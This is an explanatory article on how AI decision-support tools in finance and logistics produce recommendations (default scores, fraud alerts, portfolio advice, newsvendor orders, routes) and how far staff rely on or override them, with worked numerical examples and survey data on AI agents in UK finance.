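# AI decision-support tools in finance and logistics, and how far people rely on their recommendations

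## What decision-support tools are and what it means to rely on them

A decision-support tool is software that computes a recommendation, which a person may accept, change or reject. Banks use these tools to assess loan applications and flag suspicious payments, retailers to decide how much stock to order, and carriers to plan routes. The recommendation is the output the user sees, such as a score, a ranked alert, a quantity or a route. Many newer tools contain a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. These tools may present their recommendation as a written proposal with reasons.

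Decision authority, the right to make the final decision, may lie with the person, the tool, or each of them for different cases. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. Because people can override recommendations, results depend on them as well as on the software. A bank can lose the benefit of an accurate model if its officers override good recommendations, and a planner who notices a poor forecast can correct it.

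Two simplified cases help distinguish the terms. In the first, a loan officer handles an application for £10,000. The tool uses the form and the applicant's credit history to predict the chance of default, say 12 per cent, meaning that about 12 in 100 similar applicants would fail to repay. The officer then grants or refuses the loan. In the second, a store planner decides how many cartons of yoghurt a supermarket should receive on Friday. The tool uses past sales and current stock to suggest an order of 120 cartons, which the planner can send or change.

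The loan officer makes a yes-or-no decision about one person, waits months or years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and never learns whether a refused one would have. The planner chooses a quantity every day and soon sees if it was wrong, because the shelf is empty or yoghurt has expired.

### Who decides: four arrangements

Engineers have long graded automation by how much of the decision the machine takes over. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) sets out a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts autonomously and ignores the human. Four arrangements are enough to describe how people and tools share decisions about loans and orders.

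| Arrangement | Loan officer | Store planner | Nearest levels on the scale in Cummings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool informs | Sees a 12 per cent chance of default and no verdict | Sees a sales forecast and works out the order | 2–3 |
| The tool recommends | Sees "refuse" and must confirm or change it | Sees "order 120" and must confirm or change it | 4–5 |
| The tool decides unless stopped | Has until the end of the day to block a refusal | Has until 6 p.m. to change the order before it goes out | 6 |
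| The tool decides alone | Learns of the refusal afterwards, or never | Finds the delivery at the back door | 7–10 |

The scale fits least well where the tool only informs, because a chance of default is not a set of options. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, address this by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. A credit score automates most of the analysis and formally leaves the choice to the officer. But if the bank's policy requires officers to refuse everyone whose chance of default is above 15 per cent, the score works as a recommendation, however it is labelled on screen.

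Vendors and researchers often describe tools as "collaborative". The word fits tools that recommend and tools that decide unless stopped, because each puts forward a definite decision that a person can change before it takes effect, so the tool and the person both shape the outcome. It does not fit a tool that only informs, which puts forward no decision to accept or override, or a tool that decides alone, which gives the person no part in the decision. The two collaborative arrangements differ when the person does nothing. If an inattentive planner misses a proposed order for 120 cartons, the order goes out only if the tool is the kind that decides unless stopped.

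Whether a tool supports a decision or fully automates it depends on when a person gets involved. Under draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), human involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The ICO gives the example of a retail bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result, so the tool makes the original decision alone.

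Real organisations mix these arrangements. A lender may let the tool approve the safest applications and refuse the riskiest, and send only those with scores in between, the referral band, to an officer. AI agents, systems that carry out several steps and use other software by themselves, fit the same categories. An agent is recommending if it drafts an order and waits for the planner's click, and deciding alone if it sends the order itself. Cummings notes that critics fault such scales for focusing on who holds which role and neglecting how people and machines might work together, and that nobody meant them as rigid design rules. An organisation that uses one must still state what happens when nobody intervenes.

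### False positives and false negatives

A default-prediction tool is built to detect applicants who will not repay, so a "positive" is a predicted default. A false positive is an applicant whom the tool marks as a future defaulter but who would have repaid. If the bank follows the tool, it wrongly refuses the loan. A false negative is an applicant whom the tool marks as safe but who then defaults, leaving the bank with a bad loan. The labels depend on what the tool is built to detect, not on whether the result is good for the customer. In payment screening, where the tool is built to detect fraud, a false positive is an honest payment that the bank stops.

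If the bank lowers its cut-off for refusal from 15 to 10 per cent, it grants fewer bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid. The bank loses money it has lent when a loan goes bad. When it wrongly refuses someone, it loses some interest and may leave the applicant without a car or a business. The planner faces a similar trade-off between waste and empty shelves, although the two labels don't fit there because a quantity is too high or too low rather than true or false.

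A bad outcome does not prove that the recommendation was wrong. If the tool gives each of 100 applicants a 12 per cent chance of default and 12 of them default, its predictions were accurate, though an officer who remembers those 12 files may think they were wrong. Judging a recommendation fairly means asking whether the information available at the time supported it.

### Reliance, too much and too little

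Reliance is the extent to which a recommendation changes or determines a person's final decision. A planner who had 90 cartons in mind and orders 120 after seeing the suggestion has relied on it. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) caution against inferring one from the other in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, because people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a planner with 400 products to order before noon may distrust the tool and send its figures anyway.

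*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement matches the tool's advice. If the officer had already decided to refuse before the tool recommended refusal, her agreement does not show that she relied on it. The formulas for reliance therefore start from the cases where person and tool differ.

**Over-reliance** means following a wrong recommendation that the person could have corrected. For example, a tool estimates a 4 per cent chance of default based on an applicant's income last year, and the loan officer grants the loan even though the payslips in the file stop three months ago. **Under-reliance** means rejecting a right recommendation and making a worse decision. For example, a tool recommends ordering 120 cartons, but the planner orders 80 because last Friday was quiet. The tool had already allowed for the public holiday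 that kept customers away that day, and the shelf is empty by Saturday noon. Older research on pilots and plant operators uses different terms: in *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse".

**Appropriate reliance** means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. For example, a loan officer might accept the tool's figure for nine ordinary applications but set it aside for a tenth because the payslips are incomplete. She can't be expected to catch an error that doesn't show in any of the information she has. Reliance is usually judged only by whether the person accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this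 treats all mistakes alike. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a small fault if the officer's own judgement was about as likely to be wrong, but a serious one if she had much better grounds than the tool.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. It produces two kinds of error, usually called errors of commission and errors of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, the tool suggests 400 cartons because one customer's bulk purchase for a wedding inflated last week's sales, and the planner sends the order although the cold room is visibly half full. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool did not flag. For example, no warning appears beside an application, so the officer does not notice that the employer named on it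 closed last year. Omissions are harder to spot afterwards because everything on the screen was correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of non-AI automated systems have made both errors in settings such as aviation and task monitoring.

**Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. The planner shows it by rejecting the tool's recommendation of 120 cartons when they would have ordered 120 if the regional manager had suggested it. A planner who ignores a tool that has been wrong all month is not showing algorithm aversion if they would also ignore a colleague with the same record, because the term is defined by comparison with human advice.

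Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people that can lead to over-reliance and under-reliance, but both results can also have other causes. An officer who has three minutes for each file may accept a wrong recommendation for lack of time, even with no bias towards machines.

**Private information** consists of relevant facts that the person knows but that are missing from the tool's data. The planner knows that the school next door holds its sports day on Friday. Cummings gives the example of an automated route planner that usually finds the fastest route but may have no data on an accident or bad weather that makes the route slow or impassable. She calls optimisation software "brittle" because it accounts only for the measurable variables that its designers thought critical. Private information is the best reason for an override, but it also makes overrides hard to judge,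 because someone who saw only the tool's data might think the planner ordered the extra 60 cartons on a whim. Information stops being private once it is added to the tool's data. If a retailer feeds the local events calendar into the forecast, a planner who still adds 60 cartons for the sports day counts it twice.

### Rubber-stamping or needless overrides

People who study these tools disagree about which failure is more worrying. Regulators mostly worry about rubber-stamping, in which a person approves whatever the tool proposes without properly reviewing it. In April 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. In its 2026 draft guidance, the ICO says that involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture", and that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. In the accompanying draft impact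 assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Research on operations, the field concerned with how firms forecast, stock and deliver, often finds that staff override good advice and make the result worse. This complaint predates current AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of the equipment. It also describes the opposite failure on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that operators often make both mistakes, rejecting automation that would help and relying on automation when they should not.

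The same person can override a tool both too often and too rarely. For example, suppose a tool recommends "grant" or "refuse" on 100 applications and is right on 70. The officer overrides it 25 times. Ten of these overrides correct a mistake and 15 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, so 65 of the final decisions are right. The tool alone would have been right on 70, so an analyst comparing her with the tool might conclude that she overrides it too often. But 20 of the 35 wrong decisions are wrong recommendations that she accepted, so an auditor looking for unchallenged errors might conclude that she overrides it too rarely.

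Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published research. People working with an AI system often do worse than the system alone, which looks like under-reliance, yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong recommendations. The contradiction is resolved by separating how often a person follows the tool from how well she chooses which recommendations to override. With the same 25 overrides, the officer could have made 95 right decisions if every override had corrected a mistake, or 45 if every one had replaced a sound recommendation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that a given rate of following allows a range of accuracy. The range is widest when that rate equals the tool's own accuracy, and it narrows as people follow more often than that, until a person who always follows is as accurate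 as the tool. Telling this officer to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would not address her problem, which is that she overrides the wrong files.

The two camps also look at different decisions and count different harms. A data-protection regulator is concerned with the individual applicant, who is harmed just as much by a wrong refusal even if the bank's decisions are good on average. An operations researcher adds up waste and lost sales over thousands of orders, where frequent small, needless changes can cost more than a rare large mistake.

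Overrides are also easier to study than agreement. When a reviewer changes an order, both the recommended and final quantities can be compared with later sales. When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, the log looks the same whether they considered it for ten minutes or clicked without reading. An agreement rate of 98 per cent could mean that a careful officer has an excellent tool, or that the officer approves everything without checking. Laboratory studies cannot settle the question for working staff, since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Records from banks, stores and carriers are better evidence of how far staff rely on a tool, provided that they show what the person would have decided without it.

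## How recommendations are made in finance: credit scores, alerts and investment advice

Most recommendations in lending and payment screening start as an estimated probability of default or fraud. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends refusing the loan or investigating the payment. A loan officer who disagrees with a recommendation may disagree with the estimate or with the threshold. Managers usually set the threshold using cost figures that the loan officer never sees.

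### From an application to a chance of default

To build a default model, a bank collects records of past loans whose outcomes it knows, including what it knew about each borrower on the day they applied, such as income, debts, missed payments and time with the same employer. It then fits a formula that links those facts to later default. Logistic regression, the traditional method, works with odds, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For example, if a typical applicant has odds of 1 to 15, or about a 6 per cent chance of default, a missed card payment in the past year might triple the odds to 3 to 15. Ten years with one employer might then cut them by a third, to 2 to 15. That is 2 defaults in every 17 loans, so the loan officer's screen shows a chance of about 12 per cent.

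Many lenders now use gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The effect of one fact can depend on the others, so a missed payment may count for much less if the applicant has large savings than if her income has just fallen. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting made up 32 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported, in credit and elsewhere. Transformers, the family of models that includes LLMs, came second with 10 per cent.

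An officer can't retrace a boosted model's arithmetic by hand, so banks often add an explanation. One common method, Shapley values, splits the difference between the applicant's score and the average score into a contribution from each input. It calculates each contribution by averaging that input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. The officer might see that the missed payment added eight points and the long employment took off two. These numbers show how the model arrived at 12 per cent, but they aren't evidence that the figure is right.

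The estimates are also weakest for the kinds of people the bank usually turns away, because the model learns mainly from people the bank chose to lend to. Some lenders try to fill such gaps with "alternative data", such as cash flow and payment behaviour that ordinary credit files leave out. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that this practice can widen access to credit.

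### The cut-off and the referral band

Let p be the chance of default, G what the bank gains if the customer repays, and L what it loses if she defaults. Approving the loan is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

and solving for p gives the cut-off, p*, at which the bank is indifferent:

p* = G / (G + L)

Suppose the bank makes £600 on a £10,000 loan that the customer repays, and loses £5,400 on one that defaults, after counting the instalments already paid and any money recovered later. The cut-off is a 600 / 6,000, or 10 per cent, chance of default, which is low because one default loses as much as nine repaid loans earn. The expected profit on a loan to an applicant with an 8 per cent chance of default is 0.92 × £600 − 0.08 × £5,400 = £120. At a 12 per cent chance, it is 0.88 × £600 − 0.12 × £5,400 = −£120, so the tool recommends refusal.

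The cut-off also changes a lot when the cost figures change. If better debt collection reduces the loss to £3,400, the cut-off rises to 15 per cent and the same applicant, still at 12 per cent, is now worth +£120. An officer who overrides the refusal may accept the 12 per cent but think that the bank overstates its losses, or that it should count the customer's future business, which the formula leaves out unless somebody adds it to G. The formula also leaves out the harm to a person wrongly refused. A log that records only "officer approved, tool recommended refusal" doesn't show which of these reasons the officer had.

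The formula also needs accurate probabilities. A model may rank applicants correctly by risk and still predict an 8 per cent default rate for a group in which 12 per cent default. The bank would then lose an average of £120 per loan in that group, while its system showed a gain of £120. The usual check is to compare predicted and actual default rates within each range of scores.

It makes sense to send applicants near the cut-off to an officer because new information is most likely to change the decision there, even though the bank has little at stake on the average case. Suppose a review costs £40 in officer time. The tool would approve all applicants with a 9 per cent chance of default, but by reading payslips and bank statements the officer can pick out the one in five whose real chance is 25 per cent, leaving the others at 5 per cent. Refusing each risky applicant avoids an expected loss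 of £900, or £180 per file reviewed. Among applicants at 2 per cent, the same review might pick out one in 20 with a real chance of 21 per cent. Each refusal then avoids an expected loss of £660, or £33 per file, which is less than the review costs.

The width of the referral band therefore depends on what the officer can find out beyond the data the model has already used. If she reads only that data, she probably can't separate the risky fifth from the rest, and the bank gains nothing from the £40 it spends on each file. The band also distorts comparisons between officers, because one who sees only borderline files will look less accurate than one who sees every file.

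In some kinds of lending, loan officers no longer handle routine cases. According to the FSB, several banks use gradient boosting or neural networks to approve or decline new requests and credit limit increases, mainly for credit cards and car loans.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

A screening model gives every payment a score based on details such as the amount, the device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. The bank ranks payments by score and investigates from the top. It can stop when its investigators run out of time, which keeps their workload steady but lets more fraud through on days when there is more of it. Or it can set a threshold and raise an alert for every payment above it, so the workload varies.

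Most fraud alerts are likely to be wrong, because fraud is rare. If 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a tool flags 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 160 fraudulent payments and 998 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,158 alerts, 160, or about 14 per cent, are for actual frauds. Honest payments are so much more common than frauds that wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them produces more than six times as many alerts as correctly flagging 80 per cent of frauds.

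An investigator who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86 per cent of the time and would stop no fraud whatever. One who reads them carefully will still dismiss most of them, correctly. If frauds turn up at random, more than a fifth of all runs of ten alerts contain none. Dismissing becomes a habit because it is nearly always the right answer, and because a wrong dismissal may not come to light until a customer complains weeks later. In money laundering, where nobody may complain, the bank may never find out. (Whether investigators really do fall into the habit is a matter for the field evidence later on.)

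A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alerts correct, but it misses more fraud. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of frauds and 0.2 per cent of honest payments. The number of alerts drops to about 320, of which 120, more than a third, are correct, but the tool now misses 80 frauds instead of 40. If checking an alert costs £10 and stopping a fraud saves £500, the stricter threshold saves about £8,400 in investigators' time and loses £20,000 to fraudsters. With those figures, it is worth checking any payment with more than a 2 per cent chance of being fraudulent. A sensible threshold can therefore produce a low proportion of correct alerts, and an organisation that accepts this has to keep people attentive when most alerts are false. The calculation would change if it included the trouble caused to honest customers whose payments the bank holds up.

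The same arithmetic helps in interpreting success stories. One FSB case study describes a large, unnamed regional bank whose models warn staff when a small business's cash flow deteriorates. In 2022, the bank identified over 95 per cent of the business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. This is the share of bad loans caught, which corresponds to the 80 per cent above. The case study does not give the share of warnings that were right, and a tool that flagged every borrower would catch 100 per cent of bad loans. According to the case study, over 80 per cent of the at-risk borrowers avoided default after the bank stepped in to discuss, for example, a new repayment schedule. Some of these borrowers would have avoided default anyway, and most would have if many of the warnings were false alarms. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell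 how much the warnings, or the staff who acted on them, contributed to the result.

In another of the FSB's cases, a large international bank built an AI agent that looks for new patterns of fraud, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to detect them. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day across payments and digital banking. Its fraud analysts must approve each proposed rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20 per cent in fraud losses between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the same period in 2026. Fraud losses vary for other reasons too, so this comparison is weak evidence of the agent's effect.

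An analyst who carelessly approves a proposed rule can stop thousands of honest payments, whereas an investigator who carelessly dismisses an alert lets through a single fraud. But the analyst can first run the rule on last month's payments and count how many honest ones it would have stopped, while the investigator has no similar check. The case study does not include the number of proposed rules the analysts turned down, so it is unclear how closely they review them.

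In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, says that banks already automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree. He says they should still keep a minimum of human oversight. His colleague Ruta Merkeviciute says false positives are part of the concern.

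### Portfolios and automated advice

Investment tools recommend how much of each asset to hold. In the simplest textbook case, with one risky asset (a fund of shares) and one safe one (a savings account), the recommended share in the risky asset is

share in shares = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

The extra return is how much more shares are expected to earn than the savings account, the variance measures how widely their returns swing, and risk aversion is a number for how much the investor dislikes those swings. With an extra return of 4 per cent a year, a standard deviation of 20 per cent (a variance of 0.04) and a risk aversion of 2, the tool recommends putting 50 per cent into shares. If the extra return is 5 per cent instead, the recommendation rises to 62.5 per cent.

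Nobody can easily tell which input is right. When annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, an average over 25 years has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish an expected return of 4 per cent from one of 5. An investor may therefore follow or reject portfolio advice for a whole working life without learning whether it was good, whereas a store planner learns within days whether 120 cartons was too many.

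Automated advice services for the public, often called robo-advisers, usually show the customer a questionnaire instead of this calculation. Her answers about income, plans and reactions to losses place her in a risk group, and the service proposes a ready-made portfolio, such as 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. If she invests £10,000 and shares rise by 30 per cent while bonds stay flat, she holds £7,800 in shares out of £11,800, or 66 per cent. A service that allows a drift of five percentage points then sells £720 of shares to get back to 60 per cent. She accepted the portfolio the tool recommended, but it then rebalances each time without asking for her approval. If she misread a question about losses, every later trade is based on that mistake.

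Professional investors use tools that leave more of the decision to them. The FSB describes private-equity firms whose software suggests investments for their teams to look into. It also describes banks whose trading assistants compare ways of hedging a position, using several sources of market data in real time. The trader sees a comparison and some charts, then decides whether to place the trade. On the scale of four arrangements, these tools mostly fall under informing.

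Many private investors get advice from AI tools outside the financial industry. The FCA stated in October 2026 that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing, while only 40 per cent of consumers understood that they have no recourse if they act on advice from a general-purpose chatbot (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). When investors use these chatbots, no bank sets a threshold, logs the recommendation or sees whether the investor overrides it.

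### Drafted credit proposals

LLM assistants add a written argument to the score. In lending to small businesses, such a tool reads the applicant's accounts and bank statements, copies the relevant figures into a standard form and drafts a description of the business and its risks. A person then edits the draft and decides whether to lend. Similar assistants help analysts by searching company filings and summarising what they find.

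The FSB reports that one of these tools, the "AI Approver Assistant" of a medium-sized regional bank, cut the time needed to produce a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with over 80 per cent accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70 per cent of the generated content as valuable reference material. In every test case, it did as well as manual reviewers at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud.

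An accuracy of just over 80 per cent is low for this purpose. If a proposal contained 20 extracted figures, nearly four could be wrong, and a wrong turnover figure would affect both the narrative and any default probability calculated from it. The approver can find the error by going back to the accounts, but that is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. The 15 minutes cover the drafting. The bank's overall time saving also depends on how long approvers spend checking, and the case study includes no figure for that. A rating of "valuable" also does not show that the approvers made better decisions.

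At an insurer in the same report, the bottleneck has similarly moved from drafting to review. Its underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Simple cases used to take a day and complex ones two or three. The system now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. If each review took ten minutes, the team would still spend about 670 hours a month on reviews and would be under strong pressure to shorten them.

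### How much is advice and how much is automated

The 118 firms that answered the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Only 2 per cent of uses were fully autonomous. Others were "semi-autonomous", meaning that the system makes a range of decisions itself but brings in a person for critical or ambiguous ones, much as a referral band does. The survey gives the share of semi-autonomous systems as "24% of those", which could mean 24 per cent of all uses or 24 per cent of the 55 per cent, about 13 per cent of all uses.

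The successor to that survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. It included detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

| What firms let agents do | Share of firms | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
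| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | The tool informs or recommends |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | The tool decides alone in the cases that the rules cover |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | The tool recommends those actions and decides the others alone |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | The tool decides alone |

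The 2 per cent figures in the two surveys are not directly comparable. The 2024 figure is a share of uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two of the 105, and a firm with agents in two categories is counted in both. The type of technology has also changed a great deal. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of uses in 2024. Generative AI made up 56 per cent of the systems reported in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), which also notes that ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported that year.

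Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Of the 196 firms that answered at least part of the 2026 survey, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the questions had changed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21 per cent of finance and real estate firms used AI. Larger firms adopt AI far more often, which probably explains much of the gap. Surveys in Hong Kong differ in a similar way. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30 per cent used AI agents, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A broader study put the figure at 13 per cent, with another 56 per cent planning to introduce them, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance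 hits 90pc*.

### Where agents already act

British firms are keeping agents away from the decisions with the largest immediate consequences. DIGIT reports that no more than 9 per cent used them, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Sending automated messages to customers is more common, at 16 per cent now and 34 per cent including planned uses. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Trading firms have for many years run algorithms that buy and sell without a person approving each trade, so the restriction presumably applies to newer systems based on LLMs. The Hong Kong regulator, by contrast, found agents in use in some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of human involvement.

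These low figures for agents understate how much finance has automated, because conventional models that aren't called agents can also make decisions without human involvement. Examples include credit-card models that decline applications in seconds and screening systems that block payments in real time. A bank could truthfully report that no agent approves customer outcomes even if its scoring model approves thousands of applications a day.

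In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76 per cent expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). Two of the three organisations behind the survey, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI software to banks, and such forecasts reflect ambition more than current practice. Customers may hand decisions to AI before banks do. The FCA noted in October 2026 that AI agents can already search across financial products, manage payments and investments, and deal with other agents. When a customer's agent accepts an offer from a bank's automated system, no person on either side sees a recommendation they could override.

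## How recommendations are made in logistics: forecasts, orders and routes

An ordering tool predicts demand, then calculates how far above or below that prediction to stock. The suggested order often differs from the forecast, so a planner can mistake the difference for an error. In most inventory systems, software generates the recommendation and a person makes the final decision (Baek, Fu and colleagues, *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 2026).

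### From past sales to a forecast

Suppose a small supermarket sold 110, 80, 100, 130, 90, 70, 120 and 100 cartons of yoghurt on the last eight Fridays. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much sales vary, is 20. The simplest tool would forecast 100 cartons for next Friday, with a spread of 20. A better one would also use prices, holidays and the weather, and would estimate the spread from its past forecast errors, so that swings it can predict don't count as uncertainty.

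Many organisations forecast only a single figure, without a likely range. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) uses data from health clinics in Côte d'Ivoire that the US aid agency USAID had already used for a forecasting competition. The winning entry combined gradient boosting with a neural network, but entrants had to submit only single figures. USAID officials told the researchers that decision-makers were most interested in the upper end of the likely range, because they wanted to avoid running out.

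A more complex model may also add little. Loutis and Aïmeur (2026) tested forecasts of weekly US fuel demand in *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience*, and the methods they selected did not significantly beat the previous year's average. National totals are much smoother than one shop's yoghurt sales, so the result may not apply to stores, but it is a good reason to ask a vendor how its forecast compares with last year's figure.

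Sales records understate demand whenever the shelf runs empty. If the supermarket had stocked only 110 cartons each Friday, its two best weeks would both appear as 110, the average would drop to about 96 and the standard deviation to about 15. A tool that treated those sales as demand would order less, the shelf would empty more often, and the next forecast would be lower still. According to Hewage and colleagues, planners at the clinics often adjust the system's forecasts for this reason, or because they know something missing from the data, such as a plan to discontinue a product.

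### From the forecast to an order

For goods that spoil, the standard method is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. The rule is to stock up to the point where

chance of covering all demand = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose the store loses £6 when a customer wants a carton and finds none, and £2 when a carton expires. Another carton is worth adding as long as the chance of needing it is more than one in four, so the store should order enough to have a 75 per cent chance of covering demand. As with the loan cut-off, the recommendation depends on the relative cost of two mistakes.

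If demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it stays below the mean plus 0.674 standard deviations three quarters of the time. The recommended order is therefore 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5 cartons, which the store would round. For an order Q, with mean demand μ and standard deviation σ,

expected cost = Co × (Q − μ) + (Cu + Co) × σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

where z = (Q − μ) / σ, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. At 113.5 cartons the expected cost is about £50.80. Ordering exactly the forecast of 100 would cost about £63.80, so a tool that ignored the spread would waste £13 every Friday even with a perfect estimate of the average.

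The remaining £50.80 is the cost of not knowing demand in advance. Only a better forecast can reduce it, and halving the standard deviation to 10 would halve it.

A planner can accept the forecast and still disagree with the recommended order. Lost sales aren't recorded, so the £6 used for Cu, the cost of each lost sale, is partly a guess. If most customers would buy another brand instead, Cu might be only £2, which would make the ratio 0.5 and the best order 100.

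Goods that don't spoil quickly need a different calculation, because today's leftovers can be sold tomorrow. One common method sets a target for total stock, including stock already on its way, and orders enough to reach it. Baek and colleagues describe a version that calculates the target from the mean and standard deviation of demand, the expected delivery time, and the same kind of cost ratio. Here Cu is the lost profit on a missed sale, and Co is the cost of holding a unit for one more period.

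Suppose a store sells an average of 100 cases of tinned tomatoes a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and an order placed each morning arrives two mornings later. Today's order and the existing stock must together cover three days of sales. Mean demand over those days is 300 cases. If daily sales are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 20 × √3, or about 35. With a ratio of 0.75, the target is about 323 cases. If 90 cases are on the shelf and 110 are on the way, the tool recommends ordering 123.

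Errors in the stock record carry over into the suggested order. If 30 of the 90 recorded cases were never delivered, the order will be 30 too small, however good the forecast. Loutis and Aïmeur built a system that fills in replenishment orders for fuel depots and leaves an operator to review and confirm them. They tested how well it recorded incoming data, using synthetic transactions with deliberate defects. Integration defects fell from about 3 per cent in their reconstruction of an older design to less than 0.5 per cent in the new one. They did not test the system with operators, so it is not known whether operators would catch orders distorted by the remaining errors.

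### Adding 15 cartons for a promotion

Suppose the planner knows that yoghurt will be on promotion next Friday, but the tool's data don't include the promotion. The planner raises the order from 113.5 to 128.5 cartons. The expected cost depends on whether the promotion increases sales.

| | Order 113.5 | Order 128.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion has no effect (mean demand 100) | £50.80 | £62.50 |
| Promotion raises mean demand to 115 | £67.00 | £50.80 |

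The override costs an extra £11.70 if the promotion has no effect and saves £16.20 if it works, so it is worth making if the planner thinks the promotion has more than about a 42 per cent chance of raising demand by 15. A planner who puts the chance at 50 per cent would do better with a smaller increase, to about 122 cartons, which would cost about £54.30 on average, compared with £56.70 for the full increase and £58.90 for leaving the order unchanged.

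If the tool had already allowed for a successful promotion, adding the extra 15 cartons would count its effect twice and raise the expected cost to £62.50.

One Friday's sales can't show whether the override was right, because demand will exceed 115 cartons on more than one Friday in five even if the promotion has no effect.

### Routes

A routing tool looks for the cheapest order in which to visit the day's addresses. Ten stops can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, and a typical driver for the parcel carrier UPS in the US makes 140 to 160 stops, so no computer can compare every possibility. Routing software usually starts with a reasonable route, tries changes such as swapping two stops, and mostly keeps those that lower the cost. This gives a good route quickly, but it may not be the best one.

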